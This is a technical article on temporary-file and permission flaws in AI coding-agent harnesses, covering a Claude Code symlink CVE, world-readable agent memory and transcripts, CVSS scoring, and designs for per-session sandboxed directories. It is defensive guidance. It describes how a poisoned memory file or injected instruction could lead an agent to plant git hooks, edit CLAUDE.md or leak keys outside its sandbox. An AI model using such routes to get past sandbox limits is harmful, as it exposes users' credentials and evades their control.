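The second harm was that Bob could redirect a write. He could create /tmp/claude before anyone else did and leave a symlink where /copy expected its file. When a privileged user later ran the command, the process followed the link and wrote the text of the response over a file Bob had chosen.

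Both harms required Bob to have an account on the same host and the victim to run /copy. To plant the link, Bob also had to act before Alice's own /copy created the directory with mode 0755, because after that only she could add entries to it. The CVE record describes the victim as a privileged user, because an administrator's responses and files are the most valuable, but the permission bits exposed Alice's responses in the same way. On a laptop with a single account, no other user could exploit the flaw. On a shared server, Bob's agents could also have read the file if they had followed an injected instruction to do so.

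The fixed path caused problems even without an attacker. A1 and A2 would have overwritten each other's copied responses, and once Alice had created the directory, Bob's /copy would not have had permission to write to it.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because CISA made its assessment less than 90 minutes after the record appeared, and reading a world-readable file rarely leaves a trace.

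Version 2.1.128 fixed the flaw. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406*, it uses random names, separate paths for each UID and protection against symlinks. These measures aren't meant to separate A1 from A2, which have the same UID.

Claude Code's automatic updates delivered the fix, so the people still exposed were mostly those who update by hand or use a copy packaged inside other software. Red Hat found version 2.1.123 in its OpenShift Lightspeed product and advised anyone who couldn't update to avoid /copy on machines where untrusted users can access /tmp.

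### Whether Linux would have blocked the link

The Linux symlink rule covers only links that sit directly in a sticky, world-writable directory such as /tmp. Bob's link would have been in /tmp/claude, which he would have created himself. A new directory is normally neither sticky nor world-writable, so the kernel would have followed the link. Making /tmp/claude sticky and world-writable wouldn't have changed this, because the rule exempts links that belong to the directory's owner.

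This inference comes from the text of the rule, not from a test, and neither Anthropic's advisory nor the CVE record discusses the kernel setting. Red Hat's advice is consistent with it. GCVE's *CWE-377*, a list of flaws involving insecure temporary files, reports that Red Hat recommended turning on the symlink rule for a similar flaw in scripts from the sblim-cmpi-base package. For Claude Code, it recommended avoiding the command. Red Hat doesn't explain the difference, so this is only a hint.

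The kernel's rule did not protect the file because /copy wrote it to a subdirectory. If /copy had written to /tmp/response.md instead, the rule would have stopped the redirected write on any system that had it switched on.

### Three scores for one flaw

The flaw has severity scores of 4.4, 6.1 and 6.8 out of 10, all under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst rates a flaw on a fixed set of questions, and a published method turns the ratings into a number. GitHub, which issued the CVE record, used version 4.0 of the system. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and Red Hat used version 3.1.

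| Rating | GitHub, CVSS 4.0 | NVD, CVSS 3.1 | Red Hat, CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special conditions needed | Yes | Not a separate question | Not a separate question |
| Action by the victim | Active | Required | Required |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | Low | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | Low | High |
| Loss of availability | High | High | Low |
| Score | 4.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |

For a flaw like this one, whose effects stay within one security domain, the version 3.1 score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to the next tenth:

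Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low loss and 0.56 for high loss.

NVD and Red Hat rate exploitability the same. Both say the attacker needs local access and an ordinary account, the attack isn't complex, and the victim has to do something. Those ratings give 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 1.34. The totals differ only because of the impact ratings. NVD's give 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.44) = 4.70, for a total of 6.04, which rounds up to 6.1. Red Hat's give 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.78) = 5.45, for a total of 6.79, which rounds up to 6.8.

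Red Hat rates the confidentiality impact as high because responses may contain keys, credentials and code. It rates the integrity impact as high because the link can direct the write to any file the privileged process can change, including login keys and shell configuration. This could give the attacker the privileges of the user running that process.

The argument about integrity is more doubtful. Bob chooses the file but not the text, which is whatever the model last answered. Overwriting a file with prose reliably destroys it, but Bob can gain privileges this way only if the prose contains something that the file's reader will act on. That might explain why NVD rated the impact on integrity low and on availability high, though NVD gives no reasons. Red Hat's low rating for availability is harder to understand, since replacing the wrong system file can stop a service or keep a machine from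 starting. With Red Hat's two high ratings and NVD's high availability rating, the score would be 7.3, which the scoring system classes as high rather than medium.

The difference between GitHub's 4.4 and NVD's 6.1 comes mostly from the version of the scoring system each used. Both gave the flaw the same three impact ratings, so GitHub's lower score doesn't reflect a milder view. Version 4.0, which GitHub used, replaces the formula with a table of scores for groups of similar flaws. It also adds factors, including whether the attack depends on particular conditions on the victim's system, and GitHub judged that it does.

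### Agent memory that other users could read

Anthropic also publishes software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building applications on Claude. The Python SDK includes a memory tool that saves an agent's notes as local files for later sessions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34450* (2026), published on 31 March, reports that version 0.86.0 created these files with mode 0666. Anthropic's advisory is GHSA-q5f5-3gjm-7mfm, and version 0.87.0 fixes the problem.

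Under the common umask of 022, Bob can read the notes of Alice's agent if the permissions on the parent directories allow it. Under a umask of 000, he can also change them. According to the CVE record, many Docker base images have a permissive umask, so the flaw was worse in containers than on an ordinary server.

An attacker who edits a memory file can influence what the model does in later sessions. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text is in the agent's own notes instead of a web page. A harness that treats web pages as untrusted may well not do the same for those notes.

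The TypeScript SDK had the same flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41686* (2026) dates that advisory to 29 April. The library used the Node.js default permissions, 0666 for files and 0777 for directories, so under a permissive umask another user could also delete a memory file and replace it. Version 0.91.1 fixed this. The two flaws scored 4.8 (CVSS 4.0) and 4.4 (CVSS 3.1), and neither required the victim to do anything beyond using the tool.

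### OpenClaw's transcripts and temporary directories

OpenClaw had a similar problem with its session transcripts. Versions before 2026.2.17 created them with overly broad permissions, so other users on the same host could read them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026), the transcripts could contain secrets from tool output. A transcript can therefore expose more than a single copied response. If A1 printed a configuration file while looking for a bug, the transcript may include the file's contents even if A1 never mentioned them to Alice.

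MITRE's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026) lists two conflicting severity scores for this flaw. The CVSS 4.0 score is 6.8, based on a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. The CVSS 3.1 score is 8.4, based on high losses of all three and no account needed. The description mentions only local users reading files. Applying the 4.0 ratings to the 3.1 formula gives 5.5, so the 8.4 probably overstates the danger.

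A second OpenClaw flaw was in the check that decides which files a sandboxed session may send as attachments. According to OSV's *GHSA-33hm-cq8r-wc49* (2026), the check accepted any absolute path under the host's temporary directory, even outside the sandbox's own folder. An attacker who controlled a reference to a media file could make OpenClaw read another program's temporary file and send it out. Version 2026.2.24 accepts only the temporary directories that OpenClaw manages, and the developers added automatic tests to catch any return to the broader rule.

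Narrowing the rule to OpenClaw's own directories didn't prevent symlink attacks. OSV's *CVE-2026-32054* (2026) reports that in versions before 2026.2.25, a local attacker could use symlinks to redirect the agent's browser traces and downloads out of the managed temporary directory and overwrite other files.

Developers of other software make the same mistake. The same GCVE list includes Flameshot, a screenshot program that wrote images to a predictable temporary path and followed planted links until version 14.0.0. An agent's files can expose more, because they may contain anything it has read during a session, while a screenshot program handles one picture at a time.

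### Why limits on commands didn't help

In all of these cases, the program around the model wrote or opened the file itself. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, and /copy isn't one. Even if Alice had turned the sandbox on and granted A1 only its project folder, /copy would still have written to /tmp/claude. Setting TMPDIR wouldn't have helped either, because the path was fixed in the code. Shodan's *CVE-2026-39861*, which describes another Claude Code flaw, also distinguishes "the sandboxed command" from "the unsandboxed app".

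The disclosures didn't depend on the model's behaviour either. Even if the model had refused every injected instruction, /copy would still have leaked its responses. Testers who try to trick the model would probably miss flaws like these, but they could find them by searching the source code, as Bishop and Dilger did, or by listing the files a harness creates and their modes.

Some older defences do cover the harness, because they apply to everything Alice starts. A private /tmp for each user, set up through pam_namespace, would have prevented both harms from the /copy flaw, even with the fixed path.

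A umask of 077 is easier to set up. Fortra recommended it for a comparable flaw in its access-management product, BoKS Manager, until customers could upgrade. It would have kept the SDK's memory files private. It would probably have protected the copied responses too, since 0644 and 0755 are what the usual defaults become under a umask of 022, though a program can override the umask by setting a mode explicitly afterwards. The stricter umask would have done nothing about the planted link, because Alice's umask doesn't affect Bob's directory or his link.

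## Building a directory for one session

A harness can avoid many of these leaks and collisions by making a new directory when a session starts, keeping the session's temporary files there, and deleting the directory when the session ends. But the directory alone doesn't separate A1 from A2, because they have the same UID and permission bits that admit one also admit the other. Alice and Bob's server has few enough sessions that we can count who can reach whose files under each arrangement.

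### Counting the exposed pairs

Each of the four sessions could try to reach the temporary files of the other three, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. Four of these pairs lie within one user: A1 reaching for A2's files, A2 for A1's, B1 for B2's and B2 for B1's. The other eight cross between Alice and Bob. The table counts the pairs in which one session can read the other's files, and those in which it can change, delete or replace them. It assumes the following:

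- No session runs as root.
- Sessions reach files by their ordinary paths, not through /proc or a background service.
- /tmp has the sticky bit, and per-user and session directories have mode 0700.
- All four sessions use the same arrangement.

| Where temporary files go | Pairs that can read | Pairs that can alter or delete |
|---|---|---|
| Shared /tmp, files with mode 0644 | 12 | 4 |
| Shared /tmp, files with mode 0600 | 4 | 4 |
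| Per-user directory | 4 | 4 |
| Session directory, no sandbox | 4 | 4 |
| Session directory, and each session can write only to its own | 4 | 0 |
| The same, and no session can read another's directory | 0 | 0 |

Mode 0644 lets everyone read a file, so reading works in all 12 pairs of sessions. Only the owner may write to the file, and the sticky bit keeps Bob's sessions from deleting or renaming Alice's files, so these changes are possible only in the 4 pairs where both sessions belong to the same user. Mode 0600 also stops users from reading each other's files.

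A per-user directory has the same counts in the table as mode 0600 in /tmp, but it is safer. In /tmp, Bob's sessions can still see the names of Alice's files and take a name before her program does. The table doesn't show this difference because it counts only access to existing files.

A session directory without a sandbox also leaves 4 and 4. Mode 0700 admits every process with UID 1001, and a random name doesn't keep A2 out, because A2 can list the parent directory. The numbers fall only when the operating system limits what each session can do. If each session can write only to its own directory, A2, running as Alice, can still read A1's files but can't change them. In the last row, A2 can't read them either.

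A sandbox that relies on Landlock alone doesn't fully achieve those zeros, because A2 could still change the modes of A1's directory and its parent directories and let Bob's sessions in. Under bubblewrap, A1's directory is either read-only or missing from A2's directory tree, so the change fails.

The value of a per-user directory depends on how many sessions each user runs, because it blocks access between users but not between one user's sessions. If u users each run s sessions, there are us(us − 1) ordered pairs of sessions, and in us(s − 1) of them both sessions belong to the same user. On a server where 12 people each run one agent, a per-user directory blocks access in all 132 pairs. On a laptop where Alice runs four sessions, it blocks access in none of the 12. People who run several agents under one account therefore need session directories most, and they also need a sandbox.

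With one user and one session, there is no other session to protect, so granting access to all of /tmp can be reasonable. A developer makes this argument in GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*. GitLab's agent runs in CI jobs (automated build and test runs), and each job has a /tmp that disappears afterwards.

Session directories are useful even without a sandbox, because they prevent accidents. A1 and A2 can both write a file called results.txt without overwriting each other, and an agent that empties its own temporary directory doesn't delete the others' files. The table counts what a session could do if a web page had caused it to attack the other sessions.

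### Making the directory

The harness can create the directory like this before it runs any command for the model:

```
parent = "/home/alice/.agents"
make directory parent with mode 0700, unless it exists
p = open parent, refusing a symlink or anything but a directory
if p's owner is not me, or p's mode is not 0700: stop

lock p
repeat
    name = 12 random characters
    try to make directory p/name with mode 0700
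until it succeeds          (stop on any error except "name exists")
s = open p/name, refusing a symlink
lock s
unlock p
make directories s/tmp and s/out
```

The parent should be a directory that only root and Alice can change. Its name has to stay the same across sessions so the harness can find what a crashed session left behind. A fixed name in /tmp can cause collisions between users even when nobody is hostile. In *Recent update's sandbox feature breaks cursor on multi-user machines*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that `cargo check`, which checks Rust code for errors, failed when two people on one machine used it. Cursor replied that a shared path such as /tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache, with no per-user part, breaks on any machine with several users. Adding the UID to the name fixes the collision, but Bob can still guess the name and create the directory first.

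A folder in Alice's home directory avoids both problems, and it usually has room for a large build. systemd's guidance is to put only small files of limited size in /tmp, because it is typically in memory. If her home directory is on a network drive, locks and sockets may not work properly there, and the administrator could instead give her a private directory on a local disk.

The harness next checks the parent directory. If the directory already exists, yesterday's session probably made it, but the harness can't tell that from the name. It opens the directory and then checks the type, owner and mode through the file descriptor, so nobody can swap the directory between the check and its use. If anything is wrong, the harness should stop and tell Alice rather than repair the mode and continue, because a directory that was open to everyone may already contain planted files. This check will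 almost never fail inside a home directory with mode 0700, but it matters when someone has configured the harness to use a parent in /tmp.

If the name the harness picks for the session's own directory already exists, it picks another and tries again, as mkdtemp does. The random name prevents a new session from inheriting an old one's files, which can happen when a harness builds the name from its process number and the system later reuses that number. It isn't needed to keep Bob out, because the parent directory already does that. Names of equal length also can't be prefixes of one another, so even a harness that wrongly compares paths by their first characters won't confuse two sessions.

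Claude Code already has a directory of this kind, which Anthropic calls the session scratchpad, for files that the model writes on purpose, such as helper scripts and drafts. On Linux its usual path is /tmp/claude-<uid>/<project>/<session-id>/scratchpad/, and Claude can use it without asking for permission. It exists only in sessions that use Anthropic's own API and a claude.ai account rather than an API key. Sandboxed commands have a separate temporary directory, named by TMPDIR, which Anthropic describes as per-user. So A1 may write a script to its own scratchpad, while a compiler that A1 runs leaves its files in a directory that A2's commands also use.

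### Granting it and covering /tmp

The harness can now start each command in a sandbox that contains the session directory in place of the real /tmp:

```
for each command the model requests:
    start a sandbox in which
        /usr and other system directories are read-only
        /home/alice/billing is writable
        s is writable at its own path
        s/tmp also appears at /tmp
        /proc shows only this sandbox's processes
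        TMPDIR = the full path of s/tmp
    run the command there
```

Bubblewrap can do all of this. According to Arch Linux's manual page, it applies its filesystem options in the order they are given. A harness that mounts the host's whole file tree therefore has to mount the session's /tmp afterwards, or the host's /tmp will cover it.

A /tmp stored in a directory on the host keeps its files between commands. Claude Code and similar harnesses build a new sandbox for each command, and the kernel deletes an in-memory /tmp when its sandbox ends, so A1 might unpack an archive into /tmp with one command and find the directory empty in the next. The in-memory version looks simpler because the kernel handles the cleanup and bubblewrap can limit its size.

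Some tools hard-code /tmp, and the GitLab proposal notes that language models naturally write there too. Mounting s/tmp at /tmp handles both cases. On a Mac, Seatbelt can't place another directory at /tmp. In *Cursor-agent (sandboxed)*, a user ran Cursor's command-line agent under their own profile, with TMPDIR and Cursor's data directory both pointing elsewhere. The agent still tried to create a folder for a socket under /tmp/.cursor and failed to start. It worked once the user granted access to /tmp/.cursor. This suggests that a macOS profile should grant only the subdirectory that such a tool needs and keep the rest of /tmp closed.

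The harness has to set TMPDIR even though /tmp is now private. Alice's shell may have set the variable to a directory that doesn't exist inside the sandbox, and most tools would then try to use it and fail.

The private /proc supports one of the table's assumptions because it prevents a session from reaching another session's directory tree through /proc. The example command in Debian's copy of the bubblewrap documentation creates a new /proc and separate process numbers for this reason. Inside some containers, the kernel blocks mounting a new /proc. Anthropic offers a setting that reuses the container's existing /proc, but warns that this exposes process information a new one would hide.

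### Hiding the other sessions

If the sandbox contains only the directories on the harness's list, A2 can't read A1's files, because the parent directory isn't on the list. Many sandboxes instead let commands read most of the disk and limit only writing, as in the row with 4 and 0. The harness then has to block reads of the parent directory and allow reads of the session's own directory again.

Claude Code's `denyRead` and `allowRead` settings control which files shell commands can read, and the rule with the narrower path applies. Apache Magpie, a set of tools for running agents on open-source projects, uses them in a worked example for people who handle unpublished security reports. Its *Secure agent setup* denies shell commands access to the whole home directory, then allows the project and places that tools need, such as git's settings and the tool caches. This would hide session directories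 in /home/alice/.agents but not ones in /tmp, which is outside the home directory.

The example also makes ~/.cache writable so that development tools work. Two sessions with this configuration share that cache, so a file that A2 changes there could end up in A1's next build. Apache Magpie's developers leave another folder, ~/.local/share/uv, read-only because programs in it also run outside the sandbox. For each path that sessions share, Alice can ask whether one session could leave something there that she or another session would later run.

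An example Codex permission profile in OpenAI's documentation denies access to the entire disk and both temporary locations, then allows the workspace and the minimal set of files that common tools need. In a profile like this, Alice could also allow writes to one session's directory. OpenAI now lists bubblewrap as Codex's main Linux sandbox, with Landlock as a fallback, so a private /tmp should be technically possible with Codex on Linux.

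Alice can also give each Claude Code session its own temporary directory without changing the harness, by setting CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR to a new directory before she starts each session. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code appends a folder with her UID to that path and keeps its internal temporary files there. Sandboxed commands should then get a TMPDIR under it too, and A2's commands couldn't write to A1's temporary directory, although they could still read it by default. A project's settings file can't change this variable, so a repository that A1 has downloaded can't redirect the files.

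### When something runs outside the sandbox

Some commands can't run inside a sandbox. Claude Code lists Docker as one of them and lets users exclude such commands by name. An excluded command gets its TMPDIR from Alice's shell, so it looks for a sandboxed build's files in the wrong place.

A private /tmp adds a worse version of this problem, because the same path now refers to different files inside and outside the sandbox. Suppose a sandboxed test run writes /tmp/results.txt, and the model then asks the harness's file tool, which runs outside the sandbox, to read /tmp/results.txt. The tool looks in the host's /tmp. At best, no such file exists there and the model gets an error. Otherwise, A1 reads whatever Bob's agent left there and mistakes it for its own test results.

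The procedure above reduces both problems by making s/tmp available at two paths, /tmp and its full path on the host. TMPDIR holds the full path, which leads to the same directory inside and outside the sandbox. If the harness also sets TMPDIR to that path for unsandboxed commands, a Docker command can find what the build wrote. If a tool prints a path beginning with /tmp, the harness has to translate it before opening the file, or run its file tools inside the same sandbox. Running them inside is safer because it also puts them under the same limits. In Claude Code, for instance, `denyRead` restricts only shell commands, and the built-in Read tool follows separate permission rules.

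Running an unsandboxed command in the session directory is also risky, because A1 can create a symlink there to a file outside its sandbox. A1 can't follow the link, but a command with Alice's full rights can. An unsandboxed command should read and write only file names that it specifies itself, or the harness should check the directory for links first.

### Socket paths

The full path can be too long for a socket file. A program that creates one has to pass its path in a fixed-size field, which holds 108 bytes on Linux and 104 on macOS, normally including a final zero byte. Ordinary file paths can be far longer, so a directory may work well until a test suite starts a local database that creates a socket in it.

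Long directory names use up the limit quickly. For a session in /home/alice/billing with a 36-character session ID, the scratchpad path has 85 characters, which leaves 22 for the socket's name on Linux. For a project in /home/alice/work/clients/acme/billing-service, the path has 111 characters, which is too long for any socket. A path of the form `/home/alice/.agents/<12-character name>/tmp/` has only 37, which is a good reason to leave the project's name out.

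If CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR is a long path, Anthropic's Claude Code gives sandboxed commands a shorter TMPDIR under the system's default location, because some tools fail with long paths. Someone who set a long path to separate two sessions could lose that separation without noticing.

A short path isn't always enough, because a sandbox can also block sockets altogether. Claude Code has an optional filter that does this on Linux. According to Apache Magpie, a Mac user can list the sockets that commands may use, but the list has no effect on Linux, where the only choice is to allow all sockets or none. Allowing all of them lets A1's tests use their own socket, but also exposes the sockets of services outside the sandbox. Apache Magpie's instructions therefore allow this only with rules that hide those services' socket files.

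### Subagents

A session's subagents usually need to share files. For example, one might compile the billing program and another test it. In Claude Code, subagents run in the same process as the session that launched them and use the same sandbox configuration, so they get the same temporary directory. Two of them can then overwrite each other's results.txt, as A1 and A2 could in /tmp. If each makes its own subdirectory with `mktemp -d`, they avoid this and can still open one another's files.

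Subagents shouldn't share a directory if one reads web pages and another repairs code. The harness can create s/sub1 and s/sub2, run each subagent's commands in a sandbox that contains only its own folder, and let the main agent read both. A subagent that follows an injected instruction then can't directly change the other's files. This only works if the harness tracks which subagent requested each command, because all the subagents run under the same UID.

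According to OpenClaw, users can set its sandbox to use one container for each agent (the default), one for each session, or one for everything. An agent in OpenClaw is a lasting identity that may have many sessions, so by default those sessions share a container and the files in it. A user who wants the isolation in the table's last row has to choose "session".

### Handing over results

Once sessions can't read each other's directories, they need an agreed place to exchange files. In the procedure this is s/out, and the harness does the handing over:

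1. A1 writes the file to s/out under a temporary name and renames it when it is complete. Renaming happens in one step, so the harness never picks up half a file.
2. The harness opens the file by starting from its descriptor for s/out and refusing every symlink, which openat2 can do in a single call.
3. It checks that the result is an ordinary file of reasonable size, and copies it to a directory that Alice has set aside for exchange.
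4. It grants A2 read access to the copy.

The harness has to refuse symlinks because it runs with Alice's full rights. If A1 had followed an injected instruction and made s/out/results.txt a link to Alice's login keys, a harness that accepted symlinks would copy the keys into a directory that A2 can read.

The harness copies the file instead of moving it because a process that has a file open can keep writing to it after a move, so A1 could change the contents after the harness had checked them. A2 gets read access only, so that it can't alter a file that a third session will use.

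Passing files through the working directory, as Anthropic advises, is simpler for a single session and lets Alice see everything in one place. A separate exchange directory becomes worthwhile when sessions work on different projects, because otherwise each would need access to the other's code. Neither the exchange directory nor Sandlock's pipes make the data passed through them trustworthy.

### Deleting the directory

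At the end of a session, the harness should stop every process the session started before it deletes any files, because a test server still running in the background could create new files during the deletion. According to Debian's manual page, Bubblewrap's `--die-with-parent` option kills the sandbox's processes if the harness dies. The harness needs to stop commands that ran outside the sandbox separately.

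The harness then copies out any results and deletes the directory it created, using the path or descriptor it recorded at the start. It should never take the path from an environment variable, because another program could change the variable and cause the harness to delete the wrong directory. In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit contributed to deletion*, a user suspected that Cursor's sandbox had contributed to the loss of a workspace. Cursor replied that a worker process of another program, OMP, had deleted the directory by running `rm -rf "$TMPDIR"`, and that Cursor's sandbox never sets that variable.

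Deletion can also fail partway. Some package managers make their downloaded folders read-only, so the harness has to change the permissions before it can empty them. If a Docker container ran as root and wrote to the session directory, Alice may not be able to delete the files it left. The harness should report such leftovers, because they may contain secrets and will otherwise build up unnoticed.

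After a crash, nobody runs the clean-up. The next session can do it when it starts, using the locks from the creation step:

```
lock p
dead = every directory in p that can be locked immediately
unlock p
delete each directory in dead
```

The lock on a session directory lasts only as long as the harness that holds it, so if another process can lock the directory, its session has ended. The lock on the parent prevents the clean-up from deleting a directory that a new session has just created but not yet locked.

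Bubblewrap can also lock a file while a sandbox runs. But Linux has two kinds of file lock that normally don't block each other, so the clean-up has to test for the kind that the session took.

Anthropic describes a similar method in Claude Code, which keeps one small file for each running session. It removes the file when the session exits and clears those of crashed sessions at the next launch. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox also protects settings files that don't exist yet by putting empty read-only files in their place while a command runs. If something kills the session before the sandbox removes these files, they stay, and later sessions can't save settings at those paths. Since version 2.1.257, the command `claude doctor` lists them so the user can delete them.

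A harness may keep a session's files for a while because someone who resumes the session may need its scripts, or a developer may want to see why a run failed. Claude Code keeps a scratchpad for as long as the session's transcript, which is 30 days by default and at least one day, unless the operating system clears the directory sooner. The command `claude purge` deletes a project's transcripts but leaves the scratchpad in place. If A1 saved something there that Alice doesn't want on the disk, such as a configuration file with the billing database's password, she has to delete it herself.

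## What stays exposed on a shared filesystem

A session directory controls where A1's temporary files go and which sessions can change them, but A1 shares much more than temporary files with Alice's other programs. A1's commands may still be able to read her home directory, leave files that other programs later run, connect to background services and fill the disk.

### Reading the rest of the disk

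Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing far more than reading. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, and the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Unless Alice changes these defaults, A1's commands can read her login keys in ~/.ssh, her cloud account keys in ~/.aws, and the .env files in her other projects, where developers often keep passwords.

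A stolen secret does most of its harm after it leaves the machine. Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards their connections and checks each server's name against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, but Alice will probably add GitHub so that A1 can download code, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let a command send data out. Secrets can also leave through the model's context, because the harness sends whatever a command prints to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox.

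NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats limits on network access and on writing outside the project as mandatory, but only recommends limits on reading. That priority makes sense if the network limits hold. But most people allow a few large sites, which an agent could use to send data out, so limiting reads is worthwhile too.

Claude Code has several settings for this:

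| Setting | Effect on sandboxed commands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| `denyRead` and `allowRead` | Block the listed paths, and reopen narrower ones | Alice has to think of every path |
| `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Blocks home directories and mounted volumes, but keeps the working directories readable | Tools that keep files in the home directory may fail |
| `sandbox.credentials` with mode "deny" | Blocks listed files and removes listed environment variables | Covers only what she lists |
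| `sandbox.credentials` with mode "mask" | Replaces a secret with a placeholder | The proxy has to decrypt the command's traffic |

Masking suits a token that A1 needs to use but not see. A command reads a placeholder and sends it in a request, and the proxy substitutes the real token if the request is going to an approved server. On a Mac, Claude Code can mask environment variables this way, but it blocks commands from reading files that are set to be masked. Alice can also give a pattern that marks which part of a file is secret. If the pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can read the real file by default, so she should change that default to "deny" for any file that certainly contains a secret.

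`denyRead` and `allowRead` are easy to get wrong. The website Arrange Act Assert points out that denying the home directory and then allowing the project, as Apache Magpie does, makes the project's own .env file readable again. It recommends denying that file in the same settings and adding a matching permission rule for the Read tool. The path "." means the project in the project's settings file but ~/.claude in Alice's personal settings, so the same lines there would leave her project blocked.

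Codex's built-in `:workspace` profile apparently allows broad reading too, since OpenAI's stricter example, described earlier, has to deny access to the disk explicitly. Alice can also deny access to exact paths, such as `~/.ssh`, or to all files that match a pattern, such as names ending in `.env`. On Linux, Codex turns a pattern into a list of existing files before the sandbox starts, and Alice may have to set how many folder levels it searches. A `.env` file below that depth, or one that another program creates while the command is running, would presumably be readable.

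Strict read limits have to leave open the folders that tools need, as in Apache Magpie's example. In *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, Hartherz describes a team's default settings, which reopen the folders of several Ruby and Node version managers and of the browser-testing tool Playwright. Setting this up takes some work, but a team can do it once and share the result.

### Files that trusted programs open later

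A sandbox limits a command only while it runs, and files the command leaves behind can later be run outside the sandbox. Suppose A1 follows an injected instruction and writes a git hook, a script that git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit. The script can't do much inside the sandbox, but when Alice next commits from her own terminal, git runs it with all her rights.

Parts of the harness can cause the same problem. In Claude Code, the built-in file tools, local Model Context Protocol servers and the commands that draw the status line all run outside the sandbox. So do Claude Code's hooks, which are commands the user sets to run at particular events. If A1 could edit the file that defines those hooks, it could choose a command for Claude Code to run outside the sandbox.

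Claude Code therefore refuses some writes even in directories where sandboxed commands can otherwise write:

| Location | What sandboxed commands can't write | What would load it |
|---|---|---|
| The working directory and the directories above it | .mcp.json and, in .claude, the settings, skills, agents, commands and hooks | Claude Code |
| The working directory | Shell startup files, .gitconfig, the .vscode and .idea folders, and the hooks and config inside .git | Shells, git and code editors |
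| The top level of the working directory | HEAD, objects and refs | Git, which treats a folder with these three entries as a repository and reads its settings |
| ~/.claude | Most of the contents, including saved credentials | Claude Code, in every project |

To unprotect any path on this list, users have to turn off all of the sandbox's file restrictions. NVIDIA likewise advises that an agent should never be able to change such files, even with the user's approval, and that users should edit them by hand. `git merge` and `git checkout` fail when they need to replace a protected file, and Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Alice could instead check what the command will change and run it in her own terminal.

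In Codex, a profile that extends `:workspace` keeps both .codex and all of .git read-only. This protects more than Claude Code's list, but sandboxed commands presumably can't make commits, so Alice would have to approve commits or make them herself.

These lists leave out the project's ordinary files. A1 can't do its job unless it can edit the Makefile, the tests and the build scripts, and Alice will probably run all of them. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to treat writes to scripts and build steps as sensitive. Alice can read A1's changes before she runs anything, but people often don't. She would be safer running the builds and tests in a sandbox too, at least until she has reviewed the changes.

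Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, which agents read at the start of a session, are also exposed. NVIDIA warns that they can give an attacker a lasting influence on the agent. Anthropic's list of protected project paths doesn't include CLAUDE.md, and many users want the agent to keep that file up to date. If A1 adds a harmful instruction to it, A2 may follow the instruction in a new session the next day.

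Alice can also make her own exceptions too broad. If she lets a script in the project run outside the sandbox, A1 can edit the script and then ask to run it. A program outside the sandbox may also follow a symlink that a sandboxed command has left. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) records such a flaw, CVE-2026-39861, which allowed writes outside the workspace.

Alice can put the whole harness, including its hooks and file tools, in a sandbox. Anthropic publishes a separate program for this, the sandbox runtime, as a research preview. But Claude Code then needs permission to write its own files, including those in ~/.claude, and Anthropic tells users to deny the paths there that hold configuration. It also needs its runtime directory, which is /tmp on Linux unless the user sets CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR. If Alice follows the basic instructions without setting that variable, she gives A1 access to all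 of /tmp again.

The runtime also handles protected paths differently on Mac and Linux. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so the rules cover a repository that A1 downloads during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected paths once, when it starts. It reliably covers the top of the project and searches a few levels of folders for other copies, but misses anything the session creates later. Anthropic therefore advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session has created.

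### Shared project state

Two agents working in the same project folder can overwrite each other's work even when there is no attacker. Suppose A1 reads billing.py and starts planning a change. A2 then fixes a bug in the same file and saves it. If A1 rewrites the whole file based on the version it read, A2's fix is lost. Some editing tools check whether the file has changed since the agent last read it, but a shell command that rewrites the file usually doesn't.

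Many developers avoid this by giving each agent a git worktree, a separate working folder for the same repository with its own branch. The agents then edit separate copies of billing.py, but all the worktrees share one .git directory, which holds the project's commits and refs, small records of which commit each branch points to. When the working directory is a linked worktree, Claude Code's sandbox protects the hooks and config but lets commands write to the rest of the main repository's .git directory, because `git commit` needs to. A2 can therefore delete A1's branch, point it at a different commit or damage the stored history.

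A separate clone gives each agent its own .git directory. But when a clone is made from a folder on the same disk, git by default saves space by hard-linking the files that store existing commits, so both clones share them. Alice owns these files, so A2 could make one writable and damage it in both clones. The option `--no-hardlinks` makes git copy the files instead, which is worth the extra disk space for most projects. Regularly pushing A1's branch to a server also helps, provided A2 doesn't have permission to change the branch there.

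Worktrees also share approvals. If Alice tells A1 that it may always run `npm test`, Claude Code saves the rule in the main project folder, even if A1 is in a worktree, and Anthropic says the rule applies to future sessions. She may have approved the command because A1 works on trusted code, but A2 can then run it too, possibly after reading a stranger's web page. She should choose one-time approval for any command whose safety depends on what the agent is doing.

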